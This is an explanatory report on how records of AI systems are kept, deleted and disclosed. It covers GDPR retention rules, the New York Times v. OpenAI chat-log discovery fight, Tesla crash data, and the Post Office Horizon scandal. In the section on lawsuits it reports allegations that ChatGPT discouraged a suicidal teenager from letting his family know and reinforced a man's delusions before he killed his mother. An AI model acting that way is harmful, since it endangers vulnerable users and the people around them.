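The GDPR's storage limitation principle restricts how long organisations may keep personal data in a form that identifies people. It sets no fixed period, but allows an organisation to keep the data for as long as its stated purpose requires. Possible future usefulness is not a sufficient purpose. The AI Act's six-month minimum applies unless data protection law requires something else.

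People may also ask an organisation to erase their data. It can refuse if the law requires it to keep the data, or if it needs them to bring or defend a legal claim. Conversely, under Article 18 of the GDPR, a person who needs data for a legal claim can require an organisation to keep them even if it no longer needs them. In the burst-pipe case, the claimant could have sent this request to her insurer without knowing that the vendor existed. The insurer normally decides how its suppliers handle her data, and it would have had to pass the request on. But she would have had to ask by 31 May, when the vendor deleted the transcript, and few people know that they have this right.

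Stored records can also leak. In January 2025, the security company Wiz found that anyone on the internet could access a database belonging to the Chinese developer DeepSeek. It held more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret access keys. The longer a company keeps its records, the more a thief can take. An employer that screens 10,000 applicants a month would hold 60,000 transcripts under a six-month rule and 480,000 under a four-year rule.

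Records kept for safety can also lead the police to a user. OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that when users appear to be planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to human reviewers, who may refer imminent threats of serious physical harm to the police. At the time, it did not refer self-harm cases, to respect users' privacy. Police can also demand records. In October 2025, Forbes reported what it described as the first known US warrant for a ChatGPT user's data, in an investigation of a child-abuse website.

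In June 2025, OpenAI banned an account because of violent content. Staff considered alerting the police but decided the case did not meet the company's threshold. In February 2026, the account's owner carried out a mass shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI then changed its criteria and told the Canadian government that it would have referred the account to the police under the new ones. A lower threshold may catch more real threats, but it will also expose more people who were writing fiction or venting anger.

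Keeping chats only briefly would do little to protect users from such referrals, which depend on monitoring conversations as they happen. It mainly protects users from later demands for records. If a company deletes a chat after one month, investigators who bring a warrant after six months can't get it, whether it would have helped convict the user or clear them.

### When record-keeping changes the work

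Employees appear in these records too. Chappidi and colleagues use the term *accountability capture* for the way an organisation reshapes its work to produce records for accountability, with side effects that may be unplanned. They adapted the idea from Philip Agre, who wrote in 1993 about companies reorganising work so that computers could track it.

Agre described five phases, which an invented example can illustrate. An insurer wants to prove that humans supervise its claims agent.

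1. *Analysis:* it decides that the important event is a human overruling the agent.
2. *Articulation:* it defines an "override" and lists six permitted reasons.
3. *Imposition:* it instructs staff to choose a reason every time.
4. *Instrumentation:* its software will not close a claim until they do.
5. *Elaboration:* managers study the results and notice that some employees overrule the agent far more often than others.

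If the managers then question those employees, staff may start to approve doubtful refusals to avoid attention. The log would then show that humans almost always agree with the agent. A regulator might take this as evidence that the agent is accurate, although staff agreed partly because their decisions were logged.

Chappidi and colleagues give a similar example from office attendance. When employers began counting how often staff used their entry cards, some employees came in, had a coffee and left. Amazon responded by requiring visits of at least two hours, which meant tracking departures too.

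They used a survey to look for such effects in practice. They recruited 400 people with software development experience through Prolific, an online research panel, and surveyed 100 who said they had worked with or managed algorithmic systems.

| Answer | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| The organisation automatically records information about its system | 87% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve the system's performance | 74% |
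| Record-keeping changed the organisation | 58% |
| It uses records to monitor or improve staff performance | 47% |
| It keeps records for legal or regulatory compliance | 31% |
| Employees resisted or tried to evade record-keeping | 23% |
| Employees changed their behaviour | 22% |
| Re-use of the data is a concern | 18% |

Of the 58 respondents who saw a change in their organisation, 50 considered it positive, and some said colleagues had become more careful. Others described an "Orwellian feeling" and colleagues who became depressed or less active. One reported that people had altered large amounts of data to meet their performance targets and changed it back after the audit. An append-only log with an outside witness would have preserved both the alteration and the reversal, which is a reason to protect records from the staff who create them as well as from the company.

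The most worrying result is probably that 47% of the organisations used these records to manage staff, yet only 18% of respondents were concerned about the data serving new purposes. Some respondents also misunderstood the law. One believed that the GDPR and other rules required companies to keep business records forever, which is close to the opposite of storage limitation.

The survey is good evidence that resistance and staff monitoring happen, but weak evidence of how often they happen or whether the records caused them. The respondents came from 21 countries and volunteered through a paid panel, and most had no more than five years' experience. Each described a whole organisation from one position in it and had to guess at colleagues' motives. Even for a random sample of 100, a result of 23% would be compatible with a true figure anywhere from about 16% to 32%. The questions covered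 algorithmic systems in general, not AI agents specifically, and nobody measured behaviour before and after record-keeping began.

### Keeping less, or keeping it elsewhere

An organisation can set a *purpose limit*, which forbids staff to use accountability records for anything except investigating complaints and incidents. This takes little to introduce and addresses the 47%. But if the same managers control the records and enforce the rule, employees have to trust them. The rule is more credible if the system logs every search of the records and a works council or union can inspect that log. Authorities with a valid warrant can still obtain the records.

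*Separate custody* relies less on the managers' promise. The employer could encrypt each transcript, store it with an outside company and give the key to a third party, which would release it only for a genuine complaint. Managers could no longer browse the records or quietly delete them, and a thief would have to break into two organisations. This option protects best against worker surveillance and destruction of evidence by the company, but it is also the most expensive, and a court could still order both outside parties to hand over what they hold.

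*Staged deletion* does more to limit the damage from leaks and to meet the storage limitation principle. Suppose the employer with 10,000 applicants a month keeps every transcript for six months, then deletes all but those of the 1% of applicants who have complained, which it keeps for another three and a half years. It would hold 60,000 recent transcripts and 4,200 disputed ones, instead of the 480,000 it would hold if it kept everything for four years. That removes 87% of the text a thief could steal. However, applicants who discover a problem after six months would find their transcripts gone, and the scheme would not satisfy California's four-year rule. An employer there could move older records into separate custody instead of deleting them.

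Staged deletion is fair only if people learn of the deadline in time. In a rejection letter, an employer could state that an AI system was involved in the decision, give the record's number, and name the date on which the employer will delete it. This would cost almost nothing and would help more people than extending a retention period they don't know about by a few months.

*Access by role* addresses the conflict between an affected person's need for evidence and other people's privacy. Shi and DiFranzo propose giving each role a different view of the same record, with the views linked by one identifier. A developer might need the full sequence of steps, while an auditor needs the permissions and the version of the policy in force. An affected person may need only the action that concerned her, the authority behind it, the organisation responsible and a way to have it corrected. But whoever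 prepares her view can leave out the part that would have helped her, so an independent reviewer has to be able to open the full record when she disputes what she was shown.

These measures work less well when two people want opposite things from the same transcript. Suppose a man uses an AI agent to send threatening messages to his former partner and then deletes the chat. He may have a right to erasure, and she may need the chat as evidence. The GDPR would let the company keep it for a legal claim, but the company has no reason to do so unless it knows about her. The large chatbot providers allow themselves up to 30 days to erase a deleted chat. If they always waited the full 30 days, she would have that long to ask them to preserve it, provided she knew or suspected that he had used an agent.

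## What happened when a court ordered OpenAI to keep and hand over chat logs?

For several months in 2025, a court order required OpenAI to keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because they might be evidence in a lawsuit that those users were not part of. The New York Times had sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission, and other publishers and authors brought similar cases. According to the Wikimedia Foundation's *Why Wikimedia Is Speaking Up in a Major AI Copyright Case* (2026), the combined case covered 12 lawsuits by October 2026. The court had not yet decided the main question, whether the copying was "fair use", which US law allows without permission.

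The publishers want the chat logs because the logs could show how often ChatGPT repeats news articles or answers questions that would otherwise have brought readers to a newspaper's website. OpenAI holds the logs and controls who can search them.

### The duty to keep and produce evidence

Before a US civil trial, the two sides exchange evidence in a stage called discovery. Each side must produce relevant material in its "possession, custody, or control" if the effort is proportionate to the case. The law firm Katten explains in *Your AI Chats May Be Discoverable* (2026) that control extends to data on another company's servers. A user who can log in and export a chat history therefore probably controls it.

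Once a party knows, or should know, that a record may matter in a lawsuit, it must preserve that record and suspend any routine deletion that would destroy it. Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure sets out what a judge may do if the party loses electronic records anyway. If the loss harmed the other side, the judge may order measures no greater than needed to repair the harm. The judge may presume that the lost records were unfavourable, or tell the jury to, only if the party meant to deprive its opponent of them. Another part of Rule 37 covers disobedience of court orders, and judges can apply it to careless violations as well.

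A party faces no consequences under Rule 37(e) for losing an irrelevant record. Katten cites a 2025 ruling in the OpenAI litigation, in which the court excused the accidental loss of a different set of AI chat logs because they were irrelevant.

### The order to keep deleted chats

In January 2025, the publishers asked the court to stop OpenAI from deleting chat logs. Ona Wang, the magistrate judge who handles discovery in the case, refused to order the company to keep everything, but she asked whether it could set aside or anonymise the chats that users wanted deleted. By May, OpenAI had still not said whether it would do so without an order. Wang's *Order* (2025) of 13 May required it to "preserve and segregate" all the output logs it would otherwise delete, even when a user had requested the deletion or a privacy law required it.

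OpenAI asked Judge Wang to reconsider. It argued that it already kept tens of billions of conversations, so the deleted ones would add nothing. That argument would hold only if people deleted chats at random. Wang's second *Order* (2025), issued three days after the first, repeated a hypothetical she had put to the company in January, in which a user finds a way to read Times articles through ChatGPT without paying, hears about the lawsuit and asks OpenAI to delete the chats. A sample of the remaining logs would then miss the conversations the publishers were looking for.

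OpenAI took its objection to the district judge, Sidney Stein, on 3 June, arguing that the order overrode its users' privacy choices without any evidence that this was necessary (OpenAI, 2025). Stein upheld the order on 26 June. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that he considered it a "permissible inference" that some users would want to delete chats because they had used ChatGPT to infringe copyright.

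This was an inference rather than a measurement. Wang had asked the parties for a way to find out whether deleted chats differed from the rest, and the court later had OpenAI sample logs it had not yet deleted or compressed. The publishers have since described the sampling in a court filing, but the result is blacked out in the public copy.

Wang had said in May that the order was "not forever", according to Bloomberg's *Judge Seeks to Allay OpenAI Privacy Concerns in Copyright Case* (2025), and the two sides eventually negotiated an end to it. Maatman, Donoho and Ryan report in *New York Federal Court's OpenAI Discovery Orders Provide Key Insights For Companies* (2025) that the court approved the agreement on 9 October. From 26 September, OpenAI no longer had to keep newly deleted chats, except those from certain accounts linked to listed web domains. It still had to keep the logs it had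 already set aside. The agreement excluded requests from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK because of their privacy laws.

### From 120 million logs to 20 million

A preservation order stops records from being deleted but does not let the other side read them. OpenAI says in *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit* that the Times first demanded 1.4 billion conversations. The publishers later asked for 120 million from December 2022 to November 2024. According to Lee (2026), in *OpenAI Loses Privacy Gambit*, OpenAI objected to the cost and proposed 20 million, which it called "surely more than enough". The publishers accepted this as a first step and reserved the right to ask for more.

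The smaller sample loses little accuracy in measuring common behaviour, because a random sample six times as large reduces the margin of error only by a factor of about 2.4 (the square root of 6). Sample size matters more for rare events. If ChatGPT reproduced one particular article in one of every 10 million chats, a sample of 120 million would contain about 12 examples, while a sample of 20 million would contain about two and have a 14% chance of containing none.

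To produce the sample, OpenAI had to retrieve the logs from compressed storage and remove personal details (de-identification). In October 2025, while this was under way, OpenAI changed its position and offered to search the 20 million logs and hand over only those that appeared to involve the publishers' work. OpenAI (2025) told Wang in a letter of 14 November that handing over everything would needlessly violate the privacy of millions of users. Two days earlier, the publishers had dismissed the privacy concern as a pretext for withholding evidence (News Plaintiffs, 2025).

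Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the whole sample, then refused to reconsider. She observed in a footnote that OpenAI had already paid to de-identify all 20 million logs. She wrote that OpenAI had either intended to produce them and changed its mind, or had never intended to and had de-identified them as a tactic or for some unknown reason, and that neither explanation boded well for the company.

Stein affirmed her orders on 5 January 2026, finding them "neither clearly erroneous nor contrary to law", as quoted in the ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. Under that standard, he did not have to decide whether he would have made the same choice.

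### Why a search cannot replace the sample

OpenAI proposed several searches, including one for matching "n-grams", or runs of a set number of consecutive words. An n-gram search works well for finding verbatim copying but can miss paraphrases. For example, if an article reads, "The mayor resigned on Tuesday after auditors found the missing funds," ChatGPT might write, "Auditors traced the missing money, and the mayor stepped down on Tuesday." The two sentences share no run longer than two words, so a search for runs of five would miss the match, even though someone who read ChatGPT's version might no longer need the article.

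Relying on OpenAI's search could make the publishers' estimate much too low. Suppose 2,000 of the 20 million logs contain a close copy or paraphrase of a publisher's article, or one in 10,000. If the sample is random, the publishers can estimate that OpenAI's full archive contains about a million such chats for every 10 billion logs, with a margin of error of about 4%. If OpenAI's search finds only 1,200 of the 2,000, the publishers will estimate 600,000 instead. They cannot correct the error, because they never receive the other 800 logs.

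Whoever writes the search terms therefore decides which mistakes the other side can find. With the whole sample, the publishers' experts can write their own search, read some of the chats it misses and revise the search. The insurance claimant would have the same problem if the vendor offered to search its transcripts for her name, because the vendor files them by session number.

Chats unrelated to the publishers are also evidence. Lee reports that Wang reasoned they bear on fair use, which depends partly on whether ChatGPT's answers compete with the original articles. They could also help OpenAI, which would need chats both with and without copying to argue that copying is rare.

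A California magistrate judge applied similar reasoning to the plaintiffs in *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, a 2024 case brought by authors. Katten reports that the judge considered prompts relevant to OpenAI's defence if they had failed to make ChatGPT reproduce the authors' books. The district judge later protected prompts written by the authors' lawyers as part of their legal work, but the authors had given up that protection for any prompts they relied on in court.

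### The privacy of 20 million conversations

OpenAI's objection was serious, because most of these users had probably never asked ChatGPT about a newspaper. Their chats could contain medical questions, family quarrels or business plans. In its December appeal, OpenAI (2025) argued that disclosure on this scale was disproportionate to the needs of the case.

Wang had called the users' privacy interests "sincere", and Stein accepted that they existed. According to Lee, Stein found three protections sufficient: the reduction from tens of billions of logs to 20 million, the removal of identifying details, and a court order restricting what the publishers could do with the material. OpenAI says its access controls are designed to stop the Times from copying or printing data that is not directly relevant.

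OpenAI had relied on an earlier case about wiretapped phone calls. Stein thought users had a weaker privacy interest here, because they had given their words to OpenAI voluntarily and the company kept the logs in the normal course of business. The distinction is real, but someone who tells a chatbot about an illness has not chosen to tell a newspaper's expert witness. The other three protections probably do more to protect that person's privacy.

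De-identification is the least certain of them. Software can remove a name and phone number from a chat, but the remaining text might still reveal that a small town's only vet is being treated for a rare disease. Lee doubts that de-identification and a protective order can fully address privacy, because so much depends on what a user has disclosed. The sample leaves out some of the most sensitive material. Anderson Kill, another law firm, notes that it excludes temporary chats, deleted chats and chats from business customers' Enterprise accounts. That protects people who chose not to leave a record, but it also preserves the gap that had worried Wang in May.

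### Nineteen billion redactions

OpenAI handed over the sample on 15 December 2025, while its appeal was still pending, after an AI tool had made more than 19 billion redactions. At a hearing a month later, Wang put the number of logs at 15.4 million, which works out at an average of more than 1,200 redactions per log. She called the result "unusable". OpenAI, which had described the redactions as "intentionally robust", produced a version with fewer of them on 22 January.

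The publishers say the tool had removed the addresses of their websites and articles, according to MediaPost. They still find some of their names and web domains missing from the second version, which makes it harder to search. Software that removes every name to protect users may also remove names, such as a mayor's, that would link a chat to a news story.

The News Plaintiffs (2026) cited these redactions in a motion for sanctions on 9 July. They also accuse OpenAI of concealing two collections of ChatGPT conversations, one of 78 million and one of about 10 million. Both came from Project Giraffe, the company's internal effort to stop its models from "regurgitating" training text. The plaintiffs say OpenAI had removed personal details from the larger collection by June 2023, six months before the Times sued.

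If so, the publishers spent months negotiating over a sample that OpenAI said would be slow and expensive to prepare, while OpenAI already held one almost four times as large. But the Giraffe collections could not have fully replaced the 20 million logs. The publishers acknowledge that the collections contain no chats in which ChatGPT fetched web articles to answer a question, and such chats are central to part of the case.

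| What the publishers allege | OpenAI's position | What Wang has said or done |
|---|---|---|
| It had tools to search chats for their articles, but told the court it did not | It did not misstate its ability to search | Ordered a second deposition and the production of 88 million more logs |
| It kept deleting logs after 13 May 2025 | It did not violate the preservation order | Said in February 2026 that compliance was an "ongoing issue" |
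| It replaced more than two million logs in the sample with others | It attributed 731,402 replacements to a processing error | No finding in the public record |
| It redacted the sample so heavily that it was useless | It meant the redactions to be robust | Called the data "unusable" |

The two denials in the table come from Moreno's (2026) report on OpenAI's 14 August response. Mealey's *OpenAI Defends Actions Against News Plaintiffs’ Discovery Sanctions Motion* (2026) adds that OpenAI called its conduct routine in heavily contested litigation and accused the publishers of mischaracterising events. In July, OpenAI called the allegations "blatantly false", as quoted in *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against OpenAI* (Crane-Newman, 2026), an article from the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs.

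### How strong are the allegations?

Much of the dispute over searching the logs is about the testimony of Vincent Monaco, an OpenAI employee who had signed five sworn statements for the company. In May 2025, he stated that OpenAI had no mechanism for searching a large set of output logs for specific content. The publishers say he contradicted this in April 2026, but the crucial parts of his testimony are blacked out in the public copy of their motion.

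The two accounts may be easier to reconcile than the publishers suggest. A team that can search 78 million prepared chats may not be able to search tens of billions of compressed ones. However, Monaco's 2025 statement also covered logs that OpenAI had already decompressed, and that part is hard to defend if the publishers describe Project Giraffe correctly.

OpenAI has given two answers about the larger collection. In February 2026, it opposed producing the Giraffe chats, which it called unrepresentative and useless to the case. In May, it told the publishers that the 78 million had been available on an inspection computer since April 2025. The publishers reply that OpenAI either did not know this or let them argue for months over data it had already provided.

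The publishers say that OpenAI replaced over a million of the chosen logs, about 5% of the sample, because it had deleted the originals while the preservation order was in force. But OpenAI's general duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025, and it did not deliver the sample until December. Deletions after that duty ended might not have breached the order, although a company that has agreed to produce particular logs would normally have to keep them anyway.

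The publishers' total also looks slightly high. They write that OpenAI replaced more than two million logs, or 10%, but one million plus the 731,402 replaced because of the processing error is about 1.7 million, or 9%.

Replacing 5% of a sample has little effect on the estimate if the lost logs were typical. But suppose copying was ten times as common in the lost logs as in the rest. If one in every 10,000 other chats contained a copy, the original sample would have contained about 2,900 copies, and the altered one would contain 2,000. The publishers would underestimate the rate of copying by almost a third. Nobody can now check how typical the lost logs were, since OpenAI has said it cannot restore them.

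The court itself has criticized OpenAI. Wang's *Opinion & Order* (2026) of 7 April found that Monaco had not been properly prepared for his first deposition, in January, when he testified under oath on the company's behalf. He had prepared for two to five hours and spoken only to lawyers. He answered "don't know" more than 40 times, and OpenAI's lawyer objected more than 200 times. Wang found that this had impeded the questioning, but she put off deciding on sanctions until after the second deposition.

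### What the publishers want the court to do

The publishers want the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the 20 million logs, while still letting the publishers use them as examples of how ChatGPT works. They also want the jury to hear, as an established fact, that the logs contain "substantial and systematic" copying of their articles. If the court agreed, OpenAI could not argue that such copying was rare. The publishers also want OpenAI to pay their costs.

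Barring the sample would fit the alleged harm fairly closely. The finding about copying would go much further, because it would settle one of the main factual disputes without measuring anything. That finding would be easiest to justify if the court concluded that OpenAI had lost the logs on purpose, and the publishers argue that OpenAI's statements about its search tools prove this. Microsoft also opposes the motion. As a defendant in the same case, it fears "significant spillover prejudice", Whitford (2026) reports in *Microsoft joins OpenAI in opposing US sanctions motion against ChatGPT maker*.

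OpenAI lists no ruling on the motion in its own chronology of the lawsuit, whose latest entry is from 30 October 2026.

### What it took to test the record

The publishers have won most of the known rulings about the logs. By their own count, this took at least 14 motions, 11 hearings and six settlement conferences. They first asked for chat logs in May 2024 but did not receive a version they could search reasonably well until January 2026, 20 months later.

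The publishers also needed luck and persistence to find out what to ask for. They first saw the word "Giraffe" in June 2024, in a list of search terms attached to an email. They asked about the project's data in February 2025 and went to court over it that June. Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026) reports that on 9 March 2026 Wang ordered OpenAI to produce the 88 million logs, which date from before the company installed a filter against regurgitation. A smaller opponent might never have noticed the name, or might have given up when OpenAI replied that the publishers had misunderstood what the data was.

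The publishers also had trouble inspecting evidence on OpenAI's machines. To search the training data, their experts travelled to a room in San Francisco and used computers that OpenAI supplied. In November 2024, they reported that OpenAI's engineers had erased their programs and search results from one machine. OpenAI says that no data was lost and that a settings change requested by the Times wiped only the folder structure on a temporary drive. The publishers could hardly have disproved this without access to the machine's logs.

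OpenAI has in turn accused the Times of secretly deleting evidence of how the newspaper's own staff used OpenAI's models. OpenAI also reports that the plaintiffs withdrew a key study in October 2026, after the court granted a motion in which OpenAI pointed out that their lawyers had funded the study without disclosing it.

A well-funded opponent can thus force a company to produce records and explain them under oath, but cannot recover what the company has already deleted. Someone suing over a single conversation, as some bereaved families have done, needs that conversation rather than a sample of 20 million, and other logs cannot replace it if the company has deleted it.

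## How can a person harmed by an AI system challenge its record?

A person who sues over harm from an AI system usually has to prove that the system was at fault, but the company being sued often holds the best evidence. The newspapers suing OpenAI could afford to argue over its chat logs for many months, which most injured people can't. In the cases so far, much has depended on whether a copy of the record existed outside the company's control.

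### A crash record on a chip

In April 2019, a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, ran through a junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. The driver, George McGee, had been reaching for a phone he had dropped.

Within about three minutes of the crash, the car sent Tesla a "collision snapshot", according to trial transcripts described by Electrek (2025). PC Gamer's *Tesla claimed to have lost key evidence in wrongful death suit* explains that Teslas at the time routinely uploaded their crash data and then marked the onboard copy for deletion. That left Tesla with the only easily readable copy. During the lawsuit, Tesla said it could not find the data.

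The plaintiffs' lawyers still had access to the Autopilot computer from the wreck. Marking a file for deletion usually leaves its contents in place until the computer needs the space. The lawyers gave a forensic copy to a hacker known online as greentheonly, who recovers data from damaged Teslas. FlowingData's *Hacker accesses crash data against Tesla in $243m ruling* quotes a Washington Post report that he found the missing data within minutes, along with confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot.

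The Spokesman-Review reports that Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its own servers. Tesla said it had made a mistake and had honestly not thought the data was there, according to Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot*. Electrek calls the episode a cover-up. The recovered files prove that Tesla's denials were wrong, but not that the people who issued the denials knew they were wrong.

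In August 2025, a jury found McGee two-thirds responsible and Tesla one-third. It awarded $129 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, as *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict* reports. Tesla's share was therefore about $243 million. In February 2026, the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict, and the case is now before a federal appeals court. In November, Tesla was still arguing there that McGee's recklessness, not a defect, had caused the crash (Curley (2026), in *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

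Nobody outside the jury room knows how much the missing data contributed to the punitive award. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data, but the jury also heard about the name "Autopilot" and Tesla's failure to restrict the system to suitable roads.

The plaintiffs also needed to know what to look for. In Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025), Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that a crashed Tesla "phones home" with data such as whether Autopilot was on. Someone who knows this can ask for that data specifically. If the company then says it has nothing, a person harmed by an AI agent that runs in a data centre has no chip to examine.

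### Chats on a phone

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, killed himself in April 2025. His parents searched his phone for an explanation and found months of conversations with ChatGPT about suicide. They printed more than 3,000 pages and sued OpenAI that August. Because they had the text, their complaint could quote the chatbot's replies, including one that allegedly discouraged him from letting his family find out.

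The parents also allege in the complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, yet the conversations continued. To prove negligence, they also needed system records, such as safety tests and internal decisions, which were not on the phone. They made some progress with public documents. In October 2025, they amended the complaint to compare successive versions of OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, arguing that the company had weakened its rules on suicide before Adam's death.

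OpenAI answered that the complaint had quoted the chats selectively and that ChatGPT had urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times. It gave the court fuller transcripts under seal. A court needs the whole conversation to judge either side's account, though safe replies would not excuse a dangerous one.

The estate of Suzanne Adams had much less. Her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, killed her and then himself in Connecticut in August 2025. The estate alleges that ChatGPT reinforced his belief that she was plotting against him. Soelberg had posted videos of some of his chats online, and the estate relied on these when it sued OpenAI in December. It accuses the company of refusing to hand over the full chat history, and Ars Technica reported that the missing chats included those from the days before the killings.

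Adams was not the user, so her estate could not log in to an account and export the chats. People harmed by someone else's use of an AI system will often be in this position. OpenAI has a legitimate reason to be careful with the dead user's private conversations, and a court can decide who may read them.

These lawsuits may also end before a court examines the company's internal records. In January 2026, the chatbot company Character.AI and Google agreed to settle several cases, including one Megan Garcia brought over the death of her 14-year-old son. A settlement can spare a family years of litigation, but it leaves no public finding about what the companies knew.

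### The Post Office and its computer

The people accused in Britain's Post Office scandal had almost no records of their own. Horizon, accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the Post Office, showed shortfalls that did not exist. The Post Office blamed the subpostmasters, the self-employed people who ran its branches, and prosecuted many of them itself.

Between 1999 and 2015, courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting, according to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025). The previous 11 years had seen 90 convictions, most of them after the Horizon software arrived in 1996. The rate rose from about eight a year to more than 50. This rise was a warning about the software, but no single defendant could see it, and Post Office staff told many subpostmasters that nobody else was having problems.

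Fujitsu held Horizon's detailed transaction logs and a list of known errors, and its staff could change branch accounts remotely. Lee Castleton represented himself in 2007 against a Post Office claim over a shortfall of about £26,000. He could not show where Horizon had gone wrong. He lost, and the bill for the Post Office's costs, about £321,000, bankrupted him. Seema Misra was pregnant when she went to prison in 2010. A Post Office lawyer had received a note days before her trial about a bug that had affected other branches, but her defence did not receive it.

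In 2000, Parliament made computer evidence easier to use in English courts by repealing section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. That section required a party relying on a computer document to show that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use had made it inaccurate, and that the computer had worked properly or any fault had not affected the document. Parliament acted on the advice of the Law Commission, and according to Law Gazette, the Post Office had wanted the rule gone. Courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly.

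According to the Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025), a defendant can rebut the presumption that software worked by showing that it may have been faulty. The party relying on the software must then prove that it worked. But the best evidence of a fault is usually in the logs, which the defendant can't see. Without them, she may be unable to raise enough doubt about the software to justify giving her access.

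It is unclear how much the presumption contributed to the convictions. Post Office Scandal's *Proposed amendment to legal presumption about the reliability of computers* says that, to its author's knowledge, nobody quoted it in a subpostmaster's case. In a press release, the Ministry of Justice blames deliberate failures to examine and disclose evidence. Those failures were probably the more direct cause, since a stricter rule would not have stopped an organisation from hiding a bug. But the presumption could have mattered even if nobody quoted it, because if the Post Office had been required to show in every case that Horizon worked, its lawyers would have had a reason to ask Fujitsu about known errors much earlier.

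The evidence came out only after 555 subpostmasters sued together and obtained the list of known errors. In 2019, a judge found that bugs in Horizon had caused shortfalls. Parliament quashed hundreds of convictions with a single law in May 2024.

### The unfinished reform of the presumption

The Ministry of Justice asked for views on the presumption between January and April 2025. It suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, including with AI, and excluding what a device merely captures, such as text messages, photographs and breathalyser readings. An AI agent's transcript would contain both, because a customer's message is captured, while a risk score, a summary or the agent's reply is generated. A court would have to divide the transcript or decide which part was in dispute.

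In March 2026, Baroness Chakrabarti proposed replacing the presumption with a test of whether the court was reasonably satisfied that challenged evidence was reliable. She withdrew the proposal after talks with the minister, who preferred using the Criminal Procedure Rules. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records Lord Arbuthnot's reply that France, Germany and India have stricter requirements for computer evidence and that their courts have not "ground to a halt". Baroness Kidron asked how anyone could contest a glitch without proper access to the system that produced the evidence.

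Two months later, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, which writes those rules, discussed how to encourage compliance with *existing* conditions for admitting computer evidence, according to its *1 May 2026 agenda* (2026). This was a narrower aim than abolishing the presumption. The committee's next changes, *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026* (2026), did not alter the part on hearsay, where that agenda item belonged. In September, the ministry was still promising on its page to publish a summary of the responses it had received by April 2025.

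According to Parallel Parliament, Lord Beamish said in the same debate that the Post Office was opposing the first appeal over Capture, the accounting program that came before Horizon. The Post Office had earlier said that it held no information on Capture.

### A refused loan

The law offers more help with some everyday decisions. In an invented case, a woman in Vienna applies to a bank for a €12,000 loan in March 2027. The bank's AI agent extracts her income and spending from her statements and passes the figures to a credit-scoring company. She paid February's rent on 1 February and March's early, on 28 February, so the agent records her €900 rent as €1,800 a month. It calculates that she has €800 left after rent instead of €1,700, and the bank refuses her within a minute.

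A person harmed by an AI system first has to find out that software assessed her. From 20 November 2026, the EU's revised Consumer Credit Directive requires a lender to tell a rejected applicant if it used automated processing to assess her. She can then ask for an explanation, give her own view and have a human review the decision.

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, she can also demand a copy of her personal data, normally within a month. The false rent figure is personal data, so the copy should include it. This request is probably her best option, because she can recognise the mistake without understanding the model. But she needs the extracted figures, and the bank might send only the statements she supplied. If the bank has already deleted the figures, it can't provide them.

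For decisions based solely on automated processing, Article 15 adds a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The EU's Court of Justice interpreted this right in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to know, in a form she could understand, which of her data the system had used and how those data had led to the result.

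The court suggested that telling a person how different data would have changed the result could be enough to satisfy this duty. The loan applicant might learn, for example, that the bank would have approved her if her rent had been €900, and she could compare that figure with her lease. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step in the calculation would satisfy the duty.

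Such an explanation is harder to give honestly for a language model than for a fixed formula. With a formula, the bank can change the rent and recalculate the score, but with a language model it would have to rerun the original model many times.

Companies often object that an explanation would reveal a trade secret. The court held that companies making this objection must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the secret against the person's right. It also held that Austria could not deny access to trade secrets as a general rule. The person might still never see the information, but the company would no longer decide that alone.

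The bank could also argue that software did not make the decision alone because an employee approved the refusal. This argument has been weaker since December 2023, when the same court ruled in *SCHUFA* that a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. If the bank's employee almost always follows the score, the applicant can demand an explanation from the scoring company.

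Part of this argument would not arise under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which also covers decisions that people make using a high-risk system's output. A person significantly affected by such a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Credit scoring is a high-risk use, but the EU has postponed the high-risk rules to December 2027, so the applicant probably could not use the article in March 2027.

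An explanation under Article 86 also need not include the log. The bank might write that the system rated her housing costs as too high, without realising that the figure was wrong. She could correct the mistake herself only if the explanation included the figure or she obtained it through the GDPR.

### When a company refuses to disclose

Under the EU's new Product Liability Directive, an injured person who presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and proportionate, and it can protect trade secrets. The directive counts software, including AI, as a product, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after 9 December 2026.

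If the company does not disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to disprove this. The court can also presume a defect or causation if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that her account is likely to be true. This shifts some of the burden of a missing record to the company that should have produced it. In Horizon, by contrast, the presumption favoured the party with better access to the records.

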